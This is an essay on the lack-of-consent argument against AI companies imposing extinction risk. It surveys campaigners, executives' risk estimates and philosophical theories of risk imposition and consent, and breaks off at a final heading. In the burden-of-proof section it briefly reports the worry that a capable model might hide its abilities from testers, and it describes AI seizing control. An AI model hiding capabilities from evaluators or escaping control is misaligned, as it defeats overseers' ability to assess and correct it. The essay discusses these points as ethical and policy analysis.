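# The lack-of-consent argument against imposing AI extinction risk on humanity

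## The argument and the people who make it

The lack-of-consent argument is a moral objection to the race to build more capable artificial intelligence. Its proponents hold that AI companies have no right to expose everyone to a risk of extinction that almost nobody agreed to bear. Most of them want a pause, meaning an enforced halt to the development of more capable frontier AI, usually through a treaty. The underlying question of when one person may put another in danger is much older than the campaign for a pause, and philosophers still disagree about it.

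In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) illustrates the argument with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with two close family members when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so of course you decline.

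Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was writing in August 2025, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was about to release the GPT-5 model. He lists three differences between Altman and the taxi driver. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, whereas the risk in the taxi is given as 1%. The possible gains and losses from AI are both far larger. Finally, the driver asked the passenger for consent, while Altman has not asked the people he puts at risk. Häggström thinks all three make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's. The point about stakes is weaker than he allows, because the possible gain has grown along with the possible loss, and a passenger who would never risk her life to save five minutes might well accept a 1% risk to reach a hospital. GPT-5 came out that same month without catastrophe, but this is little evidence that the risk was acceptable,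 since the taxi driver would also arrive safely 99 times in 100.

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Building ever more capable AI exposes everyone to a serious extinction risk, meaning a chance that advanced AI causes the death of all human beings.
2. Exposing people to such a risk without their consent wrongs them, unless a special justification holds.
3. The people exposed have not consented.
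4. No special justification holds.
5. So continuing to build ever more capable AI is illegitimate.

Premise 1 is a contested factual claim. Premise 2 is the central moral claim, and it concerns what philosophers call risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm happens. The word "unless" makes the right a prima facie one, which holds until a strong enough reason overrides it. Sven Ove Hansson and John Oberdiek have each tried to explain where such a right might come from. Defenders of the companies respond to Premise 4 by citing the benefits of AI and the pressure of competition. Even if every premise is true, the conclusion does not by itself establish the need for the global treaty that campaigners want, since a treaty may not be the right way to stop an illegitimate activity.

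### What the campaigners say

On April 13, 2026, close to a hundred people rallied in front of the US Capitol with PauseAI US, a group that lobbies for a treaty. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, asked in his speech, *A future worth fighting for*, "What right do the AI companies have to gamble with our lives?" He invited the crowd to imagine NASA strapping people into rockets that it could not steer and that had a 20% chance of blowing up. The comparison understates his case, because astronauts volunteer for their risks and the public has not agreed to this one.

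PauseAI is a separate organisation with its own leadership and approach, as it explains in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. In its *FAQ*, PauseAI puts the average estimate of a very bad outcome among AI researchers at around 14%, and asks who would board a test flight if the engineers gave those odds of a crash, because "right now, we're all boarding the AI plane." The same page gives the median as 5%, which is lower but still a risk that few people would accept on a flight. PauseAI wants a ban on more powerful general systems until developers can make them provably safe and they are under "democratic control". Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, has put the complaint more bluntly: "We cannot let unaccountable US tech giants put us all at risk."

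Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told the news agency AFP in February 2026 that governments were letting private entities "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", and called this "a total dereliction of duty". He directs his criticism at governments because, according to Bove (2026) in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, he believes that the heads of the main companies would each like to stop but cannot do it alone.

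The philosopher Émile Torres is the most explicit about consent. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Truthdig, September 2026), Torres accuses AI companies of "tyranny" for building superintelligence "without the permission or consent of the people". Torres also uses "extinction" more broadly than most, to include a future in which digital successors replace human beings, even if some of those successors began as uploaded human minds. By that definition, a company could solve every safety problem and still impose extinction on people who never agreed to it.

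The campaign site *Do not accept* is designed around the lack-of-consent argument. It imitates the terms of service that people click through without reading, and lists what AI companies have "signed you up for" in clauses such as "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control". The reply "You don't have to accept this" appears beside them.

### Three versions of the complaint

These people are not all saying the same thing, and the difference matters for how much each of them has to prove.

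On the *individual version*, each person must give informed consent, as in medicine. This means that they understand the risk, are free to refuse it, and agree to it. Torres speaks this way when complaining that the companies never asked "you and me". This version makes premise 3 almost impossible to deny, since nobody has asked all eight billion people for their consent, but it also makes premise 2 very demanding. Häggström starts from the thought that Altman may not risk Häggström's life without his informed consent, then backs away from it because a rule that gave everyone a veto would forbid any project that affects many people.

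On the *public version*, the risk lacks collective authorisation, meaning approval by a legitimate public procedure that binds those who disagree. Häggström ends up with this version. He asks for elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and well-informed voters, and says that at present there is "none of this". Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, says in the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore* that her group seeks a pause "until representative oversight can be put in place". Russell's remark also fits this version, because a body can neglect its duty by permitting something only if it has the authority to permit or forbid it.

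Altman once seemed to accept the principle. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. Torres points out that no such board exists. The public version of the argument does not depend on extinction risk. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same demand about AI regulation in general: "Decisions that bind everyone must be made with everyone in the room." But this version leaves premise 3 open to dispute, because elected governments know what the companies are doing and have mostly let them continue. Someone could call that a form of authorisation, while Russell calls it negligence. Which of them is right depends on what a public has to do before its silence counts as consent.

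In the *own-estimate version*, critics condemn the companies for imposing risks that the companies themselves announce. Torres imagines the head of McDonald's saying there is a 25% chance that everyone who eats the company's burgers in the next year will drop dead the following day, and asks whether the authorities wouldn't scramble to arrest him. Elmore, in *Holly's basilisk*, a post from June 2026, writes that the companies have been "writing their own prosecution" and foresees trials for "reckless endangerment" if a disaster ever alerts the public to the danger. In an interview with Liron Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she went further and said it would be just to jail people for knowingly imposing a risk "that they openly admit to", though she allowed that prosecutors might sensibly trade the jail time for cooperation. This version appeals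 to campaigners because they can use the companies' own estimates instead of having to establish a probability themselves.

### Why consent matters most in the middle

Consent adds little to the argument when the risk of death is extremely small or nearly certain. Häggström says he would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing him, which is far below the risk of crossing a street. If a project will almost certainly kill everyone, no informed person with ordinary aims would agree to it, so asking for consent adds nothing.

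Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of a shutdown, wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a 2023 essay for *Time*, that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects every human being to die shortly afterwards. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same forecast about superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. *Book review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes its thesis that if any group anywhere builds one with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". This case rests on near-certain death, not on a lack of consent. It would be just as strong if a majority of the world had voted to go ahead, because a vote does not entitle 51% of people to kill the rest. Campaigners who quote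 Yudkowsky and then complain about consent are making two separate arguments, and a reader can accept either without the other.

In between, reasonable people disagree. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in return for the possible benefits of advanced AI. He put his own at 2%, partly because he hopes that AI would save humanity from other threats. Häggström says only that his is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. If everyone agreed that the true risk was 5%, it would exceed Aaronson's limit, but a person dying of a disease that AI might cure could gladly accept it, and neither would be mistaken about the facts. When well-informed people can differ like this, someone who takes the gamble for all of them replaces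 their parameters with his own, which is the wrong the argument is about. Elmore's position fits this reading. She told Shapira that she now puts the chance of disaster at 50 to 60%, but that the risk is "intolerable" for a reason that does not depend on disaster being more likely than not.

Häggström also warns that a developer who accepts a 2% extinction risk for GPT-5 may accept it again for GPT-6, and a competitor may do the same for its own next model. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* such releases is 0.98ⁿ, which drops below one half at the thirty-fifth release. So a person who had agreed to one release at 2% would not have agreed to a series of them.

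### What company leaders have said

The version of the argument that relies on AI executives' own risk estimates is only as strong as those estimates, which campaigners tend to overstate. De Simone told his audience that executives "routinely admit" to a double-digit chance that their product could destroy humanity, but only two of the four leaders Torres cites have given a double-digit estimate.

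Häggström traces the 10 to 25% estimate given by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to a 2023 interview on *The Logan Bartlett Show*. Amodei was estimating the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which is a broader category than everybody dying. At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". This figure, too, has been restated in narrower terms. The host of PBS's *Connections with Evan Dawson* gave it as the likelihood that AI "dooms humanity", and Torres as the chance that it "might kill everyone". It is unclear how much of the 25% Amodei would assign to extinction.

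Altman gives no percentage in any of the remarks that campaigners quote. Torres quotes his line that AI will most likely "lead to the end of the world" without mentioning that it dates from 2015, before OpenAI existed. In 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and the PBS host reports that he has since called the risk big enough to take seriously. Torres also cites Elon Musk's estimate of 20% and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who said the probability was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the May 2023 open letter on extinction risk from AI, so they cannot claim to be unaware of the risk.

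The most direct estimate of extinction risk came from an Anthropic researcher below the leadership level. In September 2026 the researcher put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, as McGreevy reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026). The researcher was responding to a colleague who had resigned and accused the company of recklessness. The estimate does not commit Anthropic's leadership to the same view. Within days the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also issued warnings, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

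### If the risk is not real

Many people reject premise 1. In 2023 Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan responded to that year's open letter by questioning whether avoiding extinction from AI was an urgent priority. More recently, the Pentagon rejected the September 2026 warning even as prominent researchers backed it, as Constantin reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026).

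To defeat premise 1, though, a sceptic has to show that the probability of extinction is negligible, not just that extinction is unlikely. A 1% risk is unlikely, and it was enough to make the taxi driver's offer outrageous. Showing that the probability is negligible requires confidently rejecting a step in the case for the risk. Häggström's steps are that machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to seize control are possible, that they may arrive fairly soon, and that they may pursue goals at odds with human welfare unless developers take great care. He considers the timing the most debatable.

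He also argues that the burden of proof lies with the developers, who should show before deployment that the risk is small. He thinks their tests cannot show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a capable enough model might hide its abilities from the testers. A sceptic can fairly answer that nobody can prove a new technology harmless against every imagined disaster. That objection is weaker here because some AI developers themselves think this disaster is possible.

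If the sceptics are right, the individual and public versions of the argument fail, at least for extinction, because nobody has been exposed to a risk that required their consent. The own-estimate version does better because it judges developers by the risk they believe they are taking. If a man points a revolver at a stranger and pulls the trigger, believing that one chamber is loaded, he acts recklessly even if all six are empty, because he is doing something he believes might kill. A developer who sincerely believes there is a 10% chance of extinction and continues, with nothing else to justify it, is also acting recklessly, even if the true chance is zero.

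If AI poses no extinction risk, stopping its development saves no lives, and the argument supports only a judgement on particular developers, which is much weaker than a case for a treaty. That judgement doesn't apply to developers who honestly think there is no risk. It is harshest on the leaders who have been most candid, so pressing it may teach others to keep quiet. It does support the practical conclusion that people willing to take what they believe is a 10% risk of killing everyone should not be the ones deciding whether to take it.

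An accused executive can respond in two ways. He can say that he never believed the risk estimate and that the talk of doom was marketing. PauseAI doubts this because scientists and activists were raising the alarm long before the companies did, and because firms usually have reason to play down the dangers of their products. If that were true, he would face a charge of deceit instead of recklessness. Or he can say that he believes the estimate but that the risk would be higher without him, because less careful people would build the same thing. Elmore calls this "the Anthropic Defense". An executive who uses it concedes that the risk is real but disputes premise 4.

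## Why exposing others to risk can wrong them

Premise 2 claims that exposing people to such a risk without their consent wrongs them. This has to hold even if the companies go ahead and nobody dies, because campaigners are objecting now, before anyone knows the outcome. But if nobody dies, it is not obvious what anyone could complain about.

Philosophers study the problem through cases of "pure" risk, in which the harm never comes and the victim never learns of the danger. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, imagines a woman who enters her sleeping housemate's room and plays one round of Russian roulette on her. The gun doesn't fire, the housemate wakes up unhurt, and the woman never does it again. Nearly everyone thinks the woman has wronged the housemate. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, gives reasons to call a wrong of this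 kind a violation of rights: no amount of fun for the woman could justify it, a bystander could use force to stop it, and the state could rightly punish it.

That suggests people have a right not to be put at risk, as well as a right not to be harmed, but almost everything people do puts someone at risk.

### The paralysis problem

Driving is the usual example. Every trip through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident will be hit and killed, and the driver hasn't asked any of the residents for permission. Smith uses an even more ordinary example, making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills the neighbour. If people have a right against all such risks, hardly anyone is permitted to do anything. Holm calls this the "Paralysis Problem" in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*.

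The obvious repair, limiting the right to risks above some threshold, has two problems. First, some risks below the threshold still seem to violate rights. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000, and a man picks one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a single bullet, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger. The risk is 1 in 600,000, but he still seems to violate the stranger's rights. Second, a threshold gives polluters an incentive to spread risk over more people, even when that makes harm more likely. In a case Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, giving his one neighbour a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm, or in a river, giving each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. Dumping it in the river may keep each person's risk below the threshold, but the chance of harming at least one of them is about 63%.

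McCarthy answers that imposing any risk on someone infringes a right, but a good enough reason can outweigh the infringement. Critics reply that this weakens rights, since a right cannot matter much if a reason as minor as wanting toast can outweigh it.

None of this does much to weaken premise 2, which concerns a serious risk. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, reports that the most common proposals for a lethal risk small enough to ignore are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. A 1% extinction risk is a hundred times higher than 1 in 10,000. A person can be unsure whether making toast infringes anyone's rights and still be sure that a 1% chance of killing them needs a justification. It is harder to say what that justification would have to look like. Driving is a useful case because it is plainly allowed even though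 it kills people who never agreed to the risk.

### Hansson's exception

Hansson starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others' actions, then looks for the conditions that override it. He considers a series of rules and rejects most of them.

Under standard risk analysis, a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh it, whoever receives them. Hansson thinks this lets people exploit one another. Suppose there is a gas leak in a factory. The only competent repairman would have a 90% chance of dying if sent in, while venting the gas would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. Expected deaths are 0.9 if he is sent in and 10 if the gas is vented, so standard analysis favours sending him in. Hansson argues that a rational person may refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

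The opposite rule would permit a risk only if it brings a greater benefit to the very person who bears it. This would stop nearly all traffic, since a stranger driving through Stockholm puts Hansson at risk without benefiting him. So he allows people to exchange risks when everyone involved gains. You and I may each put the other at risk by driving, because we both benefit from being allowed to drive. The exchange can also be indirect, as when I live beside the factory that makes your goods and you live beside the one that makes mine. But an exchange that benefits everyone could still be unfair. In a society where a protected class takes most of the gains and a lower class does the dangerous work, the lower class might be only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

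His final rule therefore permits exposing a person to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". So the risk must belong to a shared practice, the practice must leave this particular person better off, and she must get a fair share of the gains. Driving can meet all three conditions. Traffic is a single practice under common rules, nearly everyone gains from it (even someone who never drives needs ambulances and deliveries), and permission to drive is open to all on much the same terms.

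Whether frontier AI passes depends first on what counts as the system. If the system is defined too broadly, any risk passes. AI development becomes acceptable as part of technological progress, which has left nearly everyone better off, but so does drunk driving as part of road traffic. A fairer test is whether a person would do better in the same system with this one risk removed. Removing drunk drivers would preserve all the benefits of roads, whereas ending the race to build more capable AI would leave us with the AI we already have but without whatever later systems would have brought. Those later benefits therefore have to justify the risk to each person. A dying patient could benefit overall while a healthy twenty-year-old might not, and under Hansson's rule the gain to one does not make up for the loss to the other.

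The defender is right that the risk of extinction is shared more equally than most industrial hazards, since extinction would kill executives along with everyone else. But the gains may not be shared equally. A company's founders could become enormously rich, while a subsistence farmer takes the same chance of death for a much less certain reward. Redistribution could in principle correct this inequality.

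Drivers endanger one another, and each may do to others what others do to them. The risk from AI is not mutual in this way, because a few companies endanger everybody and hardly anyone else can do anything comparable in return. The companies' executives share the risk, but they are also the ones who choose to run it.

People also cannot opt out of AI extinction risk, whereas someone who hates traffic can at least move away from a main road. Hansson's rule does not strictly require an exit or a vote, so a wise despot might satisfy it. But someone has to judge whether its conditions hold, and there is no settled way to do that for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists defining acceptable risk in a way tied to actual harms as an unsolved problem, and it includes affected members of the public among those who should work on it.

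So frontier AI does not fail Hansson's test outright, but under the test the developer must justify the risk to each person exposed. Showing that AI will be worth it for humanity on balance is not enough. Even a good justification overrides a person's right without cancelling it, which suggests that the developer may still owe her something, such as compensation. Any compensation would have to come in advance, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it after an extinction.

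### Oberdiek on closing off options

Hansson starts from the right against risk and does not explain why imposing a risk would be wrong even if no harm results. John Oberdiek, a legal scholar and philosopher, has tried to explain this. In *Imposing Risk* (2017), he observes that people create most of the risks of modern life and impose them on one another, so these risks call for moral assessment.

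He measures a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have after taking due care to look into the facts. The agent's own beliefs are an unsuitable measure because a careless driver may sincerely think he is safe. Statistical frequencies are unsuitable because they depend on how a person is described, as Kenneth Simons explains in *The Morality of Risking*, his 2018 review of the book for the online law journal Jotwell. The same man may be an American male, an Indiana-born actor and a regular smoker, and each description can give a different probability of his dying in a car crash.

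This problem is acute for AI. The risk looks small if we class AI with earlier technologies, all of which humanity has survived, and much larger if we class it with the arrival of a more capable species. Oberdiek advises describing a risk in its gravest terms, so that a mining company, for example, has to consider the danger to miners and not the lower average danger to everyone in coal country. Simons objects that this does not tell us where to stop, since the danger is higher still for miners who are inattentive or already ill. Likewise, the gravest available description of AI is that it will kill everyone, and a reasonable person need not accept that description just because it is the gravest.

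Oberdiek also distinguishes whether an agent is culpable from whether the act is wrong. So if AI companies are reckless by their own estimates, that may show only that they are culpable. But the estimates of people who build these systems are evidence that a reasonable person would take into account.

Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that exposing people to risk can wrong them by reducing their autonomy. He follows the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that people run their own lives only if they have enough worthwhile options. If I lay a trap on a path, I take away your option of walking there safely, even if you never go that way and never hear of the trap. A drunk driver likewise takes away safe options from people in the cars around her. Oberdiek concedes that some risks don't reduce autonomy. For example, a trap in a remote forest makes no difference to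 the autonomy of someone who spends his life in a city.

Simons doubts that our real objection to risk is that it takes away options. Suppose a man means to sit in his chair for a while. A gunman fires a shot that will kill him only if he sits still, which closes off one option. Someone else rigs up a device that will kill him if he moves at all, which closes off every option except sitting still. Oberdiek's account seems to imply that the device is much worse, yet the man is far more likely to die from the gun. Oberdiek could answer that options differ in importance and that the one the man is about to take matters most. But this answer brings in the likelihood of death, which is what Simons thought mattered in the first place.

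An earlier review in Jotwell raises a different doubt. If a stranger points a revolver at you during dinner and it does not fire, your options afterwards are the same as before. The natural reply is that you had fewer options for a moment, just as a man locked in a room is not free to leave even if he never tries the door. Bowen's objection, which seems to me the most damaging, is that babies and people in the last stages of Alzheimer's disease have no autonomous choices to lose, but playing Russian roulette on them is obviously wrong.

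In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe (2021) imagines Beth firing a six-shooter at an unsuspecting man on a park bench. She reasonably believes that one chamber holds a bullet, but the round she loaded is a blank. By Oberdiek's evidence-based measure, she has imposed a one-in-six risk of death on the man. Rowe argues that this risk does not harm him, because it exists only in her mind and so cannot have set back any of his interests. A defender of Oberdiek can reply that having safe options is a non-material interest, which someone can damage without affecting the victim's body or mind. Rowe is unconvinced, because mistakenly believing that a path contains a trap does not make the path unsafe, as a real trap would.

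Premise 2 can be true even if Rowe's argument is right, because it requires only that the risk wrongs people. Rowe thinks Beth wrongs the man, though less seriously if the risk is not also a harm. There are also other ways to ground the right. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) describes the legal philosopher Stephen Perry's view that risks are not harms but can still infringe rights. On this view, which also covers the baby, our basic interest in not being harmed gives rise to a second interest in that first interest being secure.

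### Options and the end of everyone

The trap is a poor analogy for extinction risk, because you can walk around a trap if you know where it is, but no choice an ordinary person makes will reduce her risk from advanced AI. The closest case in the literature is a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. Simons points out that this gravely threatens the patient's autonomy in one sense, because death would end all his choices. But it doesn't make any of his options less safe than the others, and that was the kind of loss Oberdiek had in mind.

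A risk of extinction does the most damage to options that pay off late or that depend on other people outliving us. Having a child, planting a forest and spending thirty years on a book all become worse bets, while a good dinner tonight stays about as attractive as it was. People undertake such long projects knowing that they will die, partly because others will carry on, but extinction would remove those others too. I think this is the best use that campaigners can make of Oberdiek's account, though it explains only a small part of what is wrong with risking everyone's life.

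Oberdiek holds that a risk is permissible if no one, weighing the benefits and burdens to each person, could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. This test seems too strict, because an Amish farmer who gets nothing from motorways could object to a principle that allows driving. Oberdiek replies that we should consider all activities "with the same risk profile", and even the farmer gains from some activities that are about as risky and as useful as driving. Simons worries that this reply brings back the adding together of different people's gains, which Oberdiek rejects elsewhere.

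For AI, however, the reply works against the developers. A general permission to do things as risky as driving leaves nearly everyone better off, but a general permission to take 1% risks of killing everyone would be a disaster because the risks would add up, as Häggström warns about successive AI models. A developer would have to show that AI is so much more valuable than other such gambles that it should be permitted when they are not.

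### Does a complaint shrink with the odds?

Oberdiek's test belongs to a family of theories called contractualism, whose best-known defender is T. M. Scanlon. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints one by one without adding them up, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one person's death. It is less clear what they should say when nobody knows who will die.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues that a person's complaint against a risk weakens as the harm becomes less likely. This is the *ex ante* view, which assesses complaints as they stand before the act. The rival *ex post* view considers the complaints people will have once the outcome is known. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates the difference with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. The first vaccine saves them all but paralyses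 one of each child's legs. The second gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.

If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child and the first only 8. On the ex ante view, we should therefore choose the second, and we can tell every child that we did what was best for her. On the ex post view, we should choose the first, because we expect the second to kill about a thousand children, and a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Scanlon first held the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting an earlier version of Frick's paper.

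Rüger thinks he should not have. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with scars that lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, you should save her on both views. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain kills one person and 9.52 if he scars 25, so on the ex ante view you should let him kill. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should mean that someone dies.

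As Aaron James describes in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), ex post complaints make most public policy hard to justify, while ex ante complaints make contractualism hard to tell apart from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a compromise, in which a complaint is weaker when the objective chance of harm is lower, but not when we are merely ignorant of whether harm will occur. This distinction could matter a great deal for AI, because if a particular system is already bound to be either safe or lethal and we don't know which, a "1% risk" from it reflects our ignorance and would not weaken anyone's complaint.

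The plain ex ante view is more favorable to developers than campaigners may expect. On the same scale, someone whose life is worth 8 should accept a 1% chance of death if success would raise it to just 8.09, because 99% of 8.09 is slightly more than 8. At a 10% risk, success would have to raise it to 8.89. Someone already at 9.95 should refuse even the 1% risk, since the scale stops at 10. So a developer who wants to show that the gamble is good for everyone must show that it is good even for people whose lives are already going well.

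### Eight billion risks or one

A 1% risk of death could be imposed on each of eight billion people in different ways. Each person could face a separate risk, as if everyone drew from their own bag of a hundred balls, or a single draw could decide whether everyone lives or everyone dies.

| | Separate risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 1% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 80 million |
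| What actually happens | Almost certainly within 30,000 of 80 million deaths | No deaths (99%) or eight billion (1%) |
| Chance that humanity dies out | Effectively zero | 1% |

The ex ante view treats these two cases as equally bad because each person has the same complaint in both, one that is 1% as strong as a complaint against certain death. The view is right that in either case a developer owes each person a justification, and that small conveniences for billions of others do not provide one.

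The ex post view gives the stranger result that the extinction gamble is better than separate risks, if what matters is whether someone is almost sure to die. Millions of people will certainly have the strongest possible complaint if the risks are separate, whereas there is a 99% chance that nobody will have such a complaint if the risk is shared. An ex post theorist could avoid this result by giving full weight to the worst possible outcome, however unlikely, but that would rule out driving and bring back the paralysis problem.

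Many people think the shared risk is far worse than the separate risks, but individual complaints can explain only part of this. A parent may mind dying much more if her children die too. But the shared risk would leave no one to mourn, whereas the separate risks would leave billions of people in mourning. Some readers will think the shared risk is better because it will probably kill no one, which is reasonable if all that matters is what happens to people now alive.

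These theories don't account for the rest of what makes extinction special. The first disaster would leave more than 7.9 billion people to rebuild and make sure it never happened again. After the second, there would be no recovery and no later generations. Rüger explains that contractualism excludes impersonal reasons like these, such as the overall value of an outcome, because they are not any individual's complaint.

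Expected deaths do not capture the difference either. Hansson notes that the usual case for minimising them relies on large numbers. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, they really will save about a hundred people a year, because chance variations even out over many accidents. He adds that some extreme effects, such as nuclear war, could never even out this way. The same is true of the shared gamble, which has an expected death toll of 80 million but no chance of an actual toll of 80 million. Campaigners who think extinction is worse than an equal number of expected deaths therefore need a further argument, about the value of humanity's future, and that argument would apply even if everyone alive had agreed to the risk.

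## What could count as consent, and how other technologies compare

Premise 3 is that the people exposed to the risk have not consented to it. This is almost undeniable on the individual version of the argument, which requires each person's consent, but hardly any dam, airport or power station could meet that standard either. The premise is more interesting if some workable kind of consent exists and the companies still lack it.

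### The veto problem

Informed consent became the rule in medicine during the twentieth century. It replaced the assumption that "doctor knows best", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, calls the voluntary consent of medical research subjects "absolutely essential". A patient may refuse even an operation that would save her life.

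If this rule applied to everyone on Earth, any one person could block a project. This is called the veto problem. Even if all but one person in a million accepted the risk from AI, 8,000 people would still refuse, and each of them could stop it. Häggström gave up on individual consent because of this problem. He quotes Hansson, who thinks the term "informed consent" no longer fits if we drop the veto, because the procedure then "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

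Hansson has other doubts about applying informed consent outside medicine. One is that engineers often cannot say exactly whom a project will affect, though extinction would affect everyone. A more serious one is that informed consent only lets people accept or reject a plan that somebody else has already made. Suppose a company asked the world to accept or reject superintelligence at a 5% risk of extinction. Many people would rather wait twenty years for better safety methods, or build only specialised medical systems, but they could not express either preference by answering yes or no.

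Medicine also differs from engineering in its aims and in how much people know about the risks. *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) compares the two fields on these points, among others. A surgeon operates for the patient's benefit and can quote complication rates from earlier operations, but no such rates exist for superintelligence. People can still consent to unknown risks, as the first volunteers in a drug trial do. Their consent counts because they know that the risks are unknown and can leave the trial.

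Philosophers have proposed kinds of group consent that would not give each person a veto, though Wong warns in *Consenting to Geoengineering* that these remain controversial. One idea is to give people a say in proportion to what they have at stake. That makes sense for an airport, where a family under the flight path has more to lose than a taxpayer at the other end of the country. With extinction, everyone has a life at stake, so the proposal would give everyone a roughly equal say.

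Häggström reaches roughly the same conclusion. He thinks the companies would owe the public a democratic say even if AI were certain not to kill anyone, because he expects their success to severely disrupt every part of the labour market.

### Using the products, and keeping quiet

Many people choose to use AI chatbots, which could count as consent, but only to very little. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe may know nothing about extinction risk, and other people may use chatbots only because their employers expect it. Users have also agreed only to a product, while the companies are pursuing something much larger. *AGI and Democracy* (2024) points out that five of the world's seven most valuable companies had an explicit mission to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person across most intellectual work. It asks whether pursuing that goal is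 itself "consistent with democratic values", a question that sales of AI products cannot settle.

Even perfectly informed users could accept the risk only for themselves. If a billion of them did, seven billion other people would still be in danger. Secondhand smoke raises the same problem, because a smoker can't accept the risk on behalf of the people sitting nearby.

A more academic version holds that people who accept one technology have implicitly consented to others that are about as dangerous. Wong objects that this requires an objective measure of risk, which we lack when the probabilities are unknown. It also assumes that people's values carry over from one setting to another, and it lets whoever measures the risk decide for everyone else. That last problem would be especially serious for AI, since the people best placed to measure its risk mostly work for AI companies.

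Silence is a better candidate, because it sometimes is consent. If the chair of a committee proposes moving Thursday's meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none, the members have agreed. The political philosopher A. John Simmons used a similar example to work out when silence counts as consent. People must know that someone is asking for their agreement, they must have a fair chance to object, and the consequences of objecting must not be too bad. Hardly any of this holds for AI. Nobody has told a farmer in Malawi, for example, that his silence will count as consent or how he could object.

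The silence of governments is harder to dismiss, and in some cases they have also rejected AI regulation. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) recount in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill partly motivated by existential risk. Elected officials made these decisions, which are the best evidence that an American defender of the companies can offer against premise 3.

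But this is weak evidence of consent. Biden's order dealt with issues such as fraud and cybersecurity, so revoking it decided nothing about extinction. Newsom's veto is more relevant, but a governor can reject a bill as badly designed without approving the danger it was meant to reduce. Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a duty under international law to regulate the extinction risk from AI. They base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction when the harm could be irreversible. They admit that the principle's exact legal reach is still in dispute, but if they are right, a government that does nothing is neglecting its citizens and can hardly claim to consent for them.

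Any single government's authority to accept risks is also limited. Wong describes a proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer under which a decision on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change) is legitimate if it comes from legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. The US government may be entitled to accept a risk on behalf of the people who live in the United States, but they are only about 4% of the world's population, and the risk of extinction from AI also falls on everyone else.

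### What people would agree to

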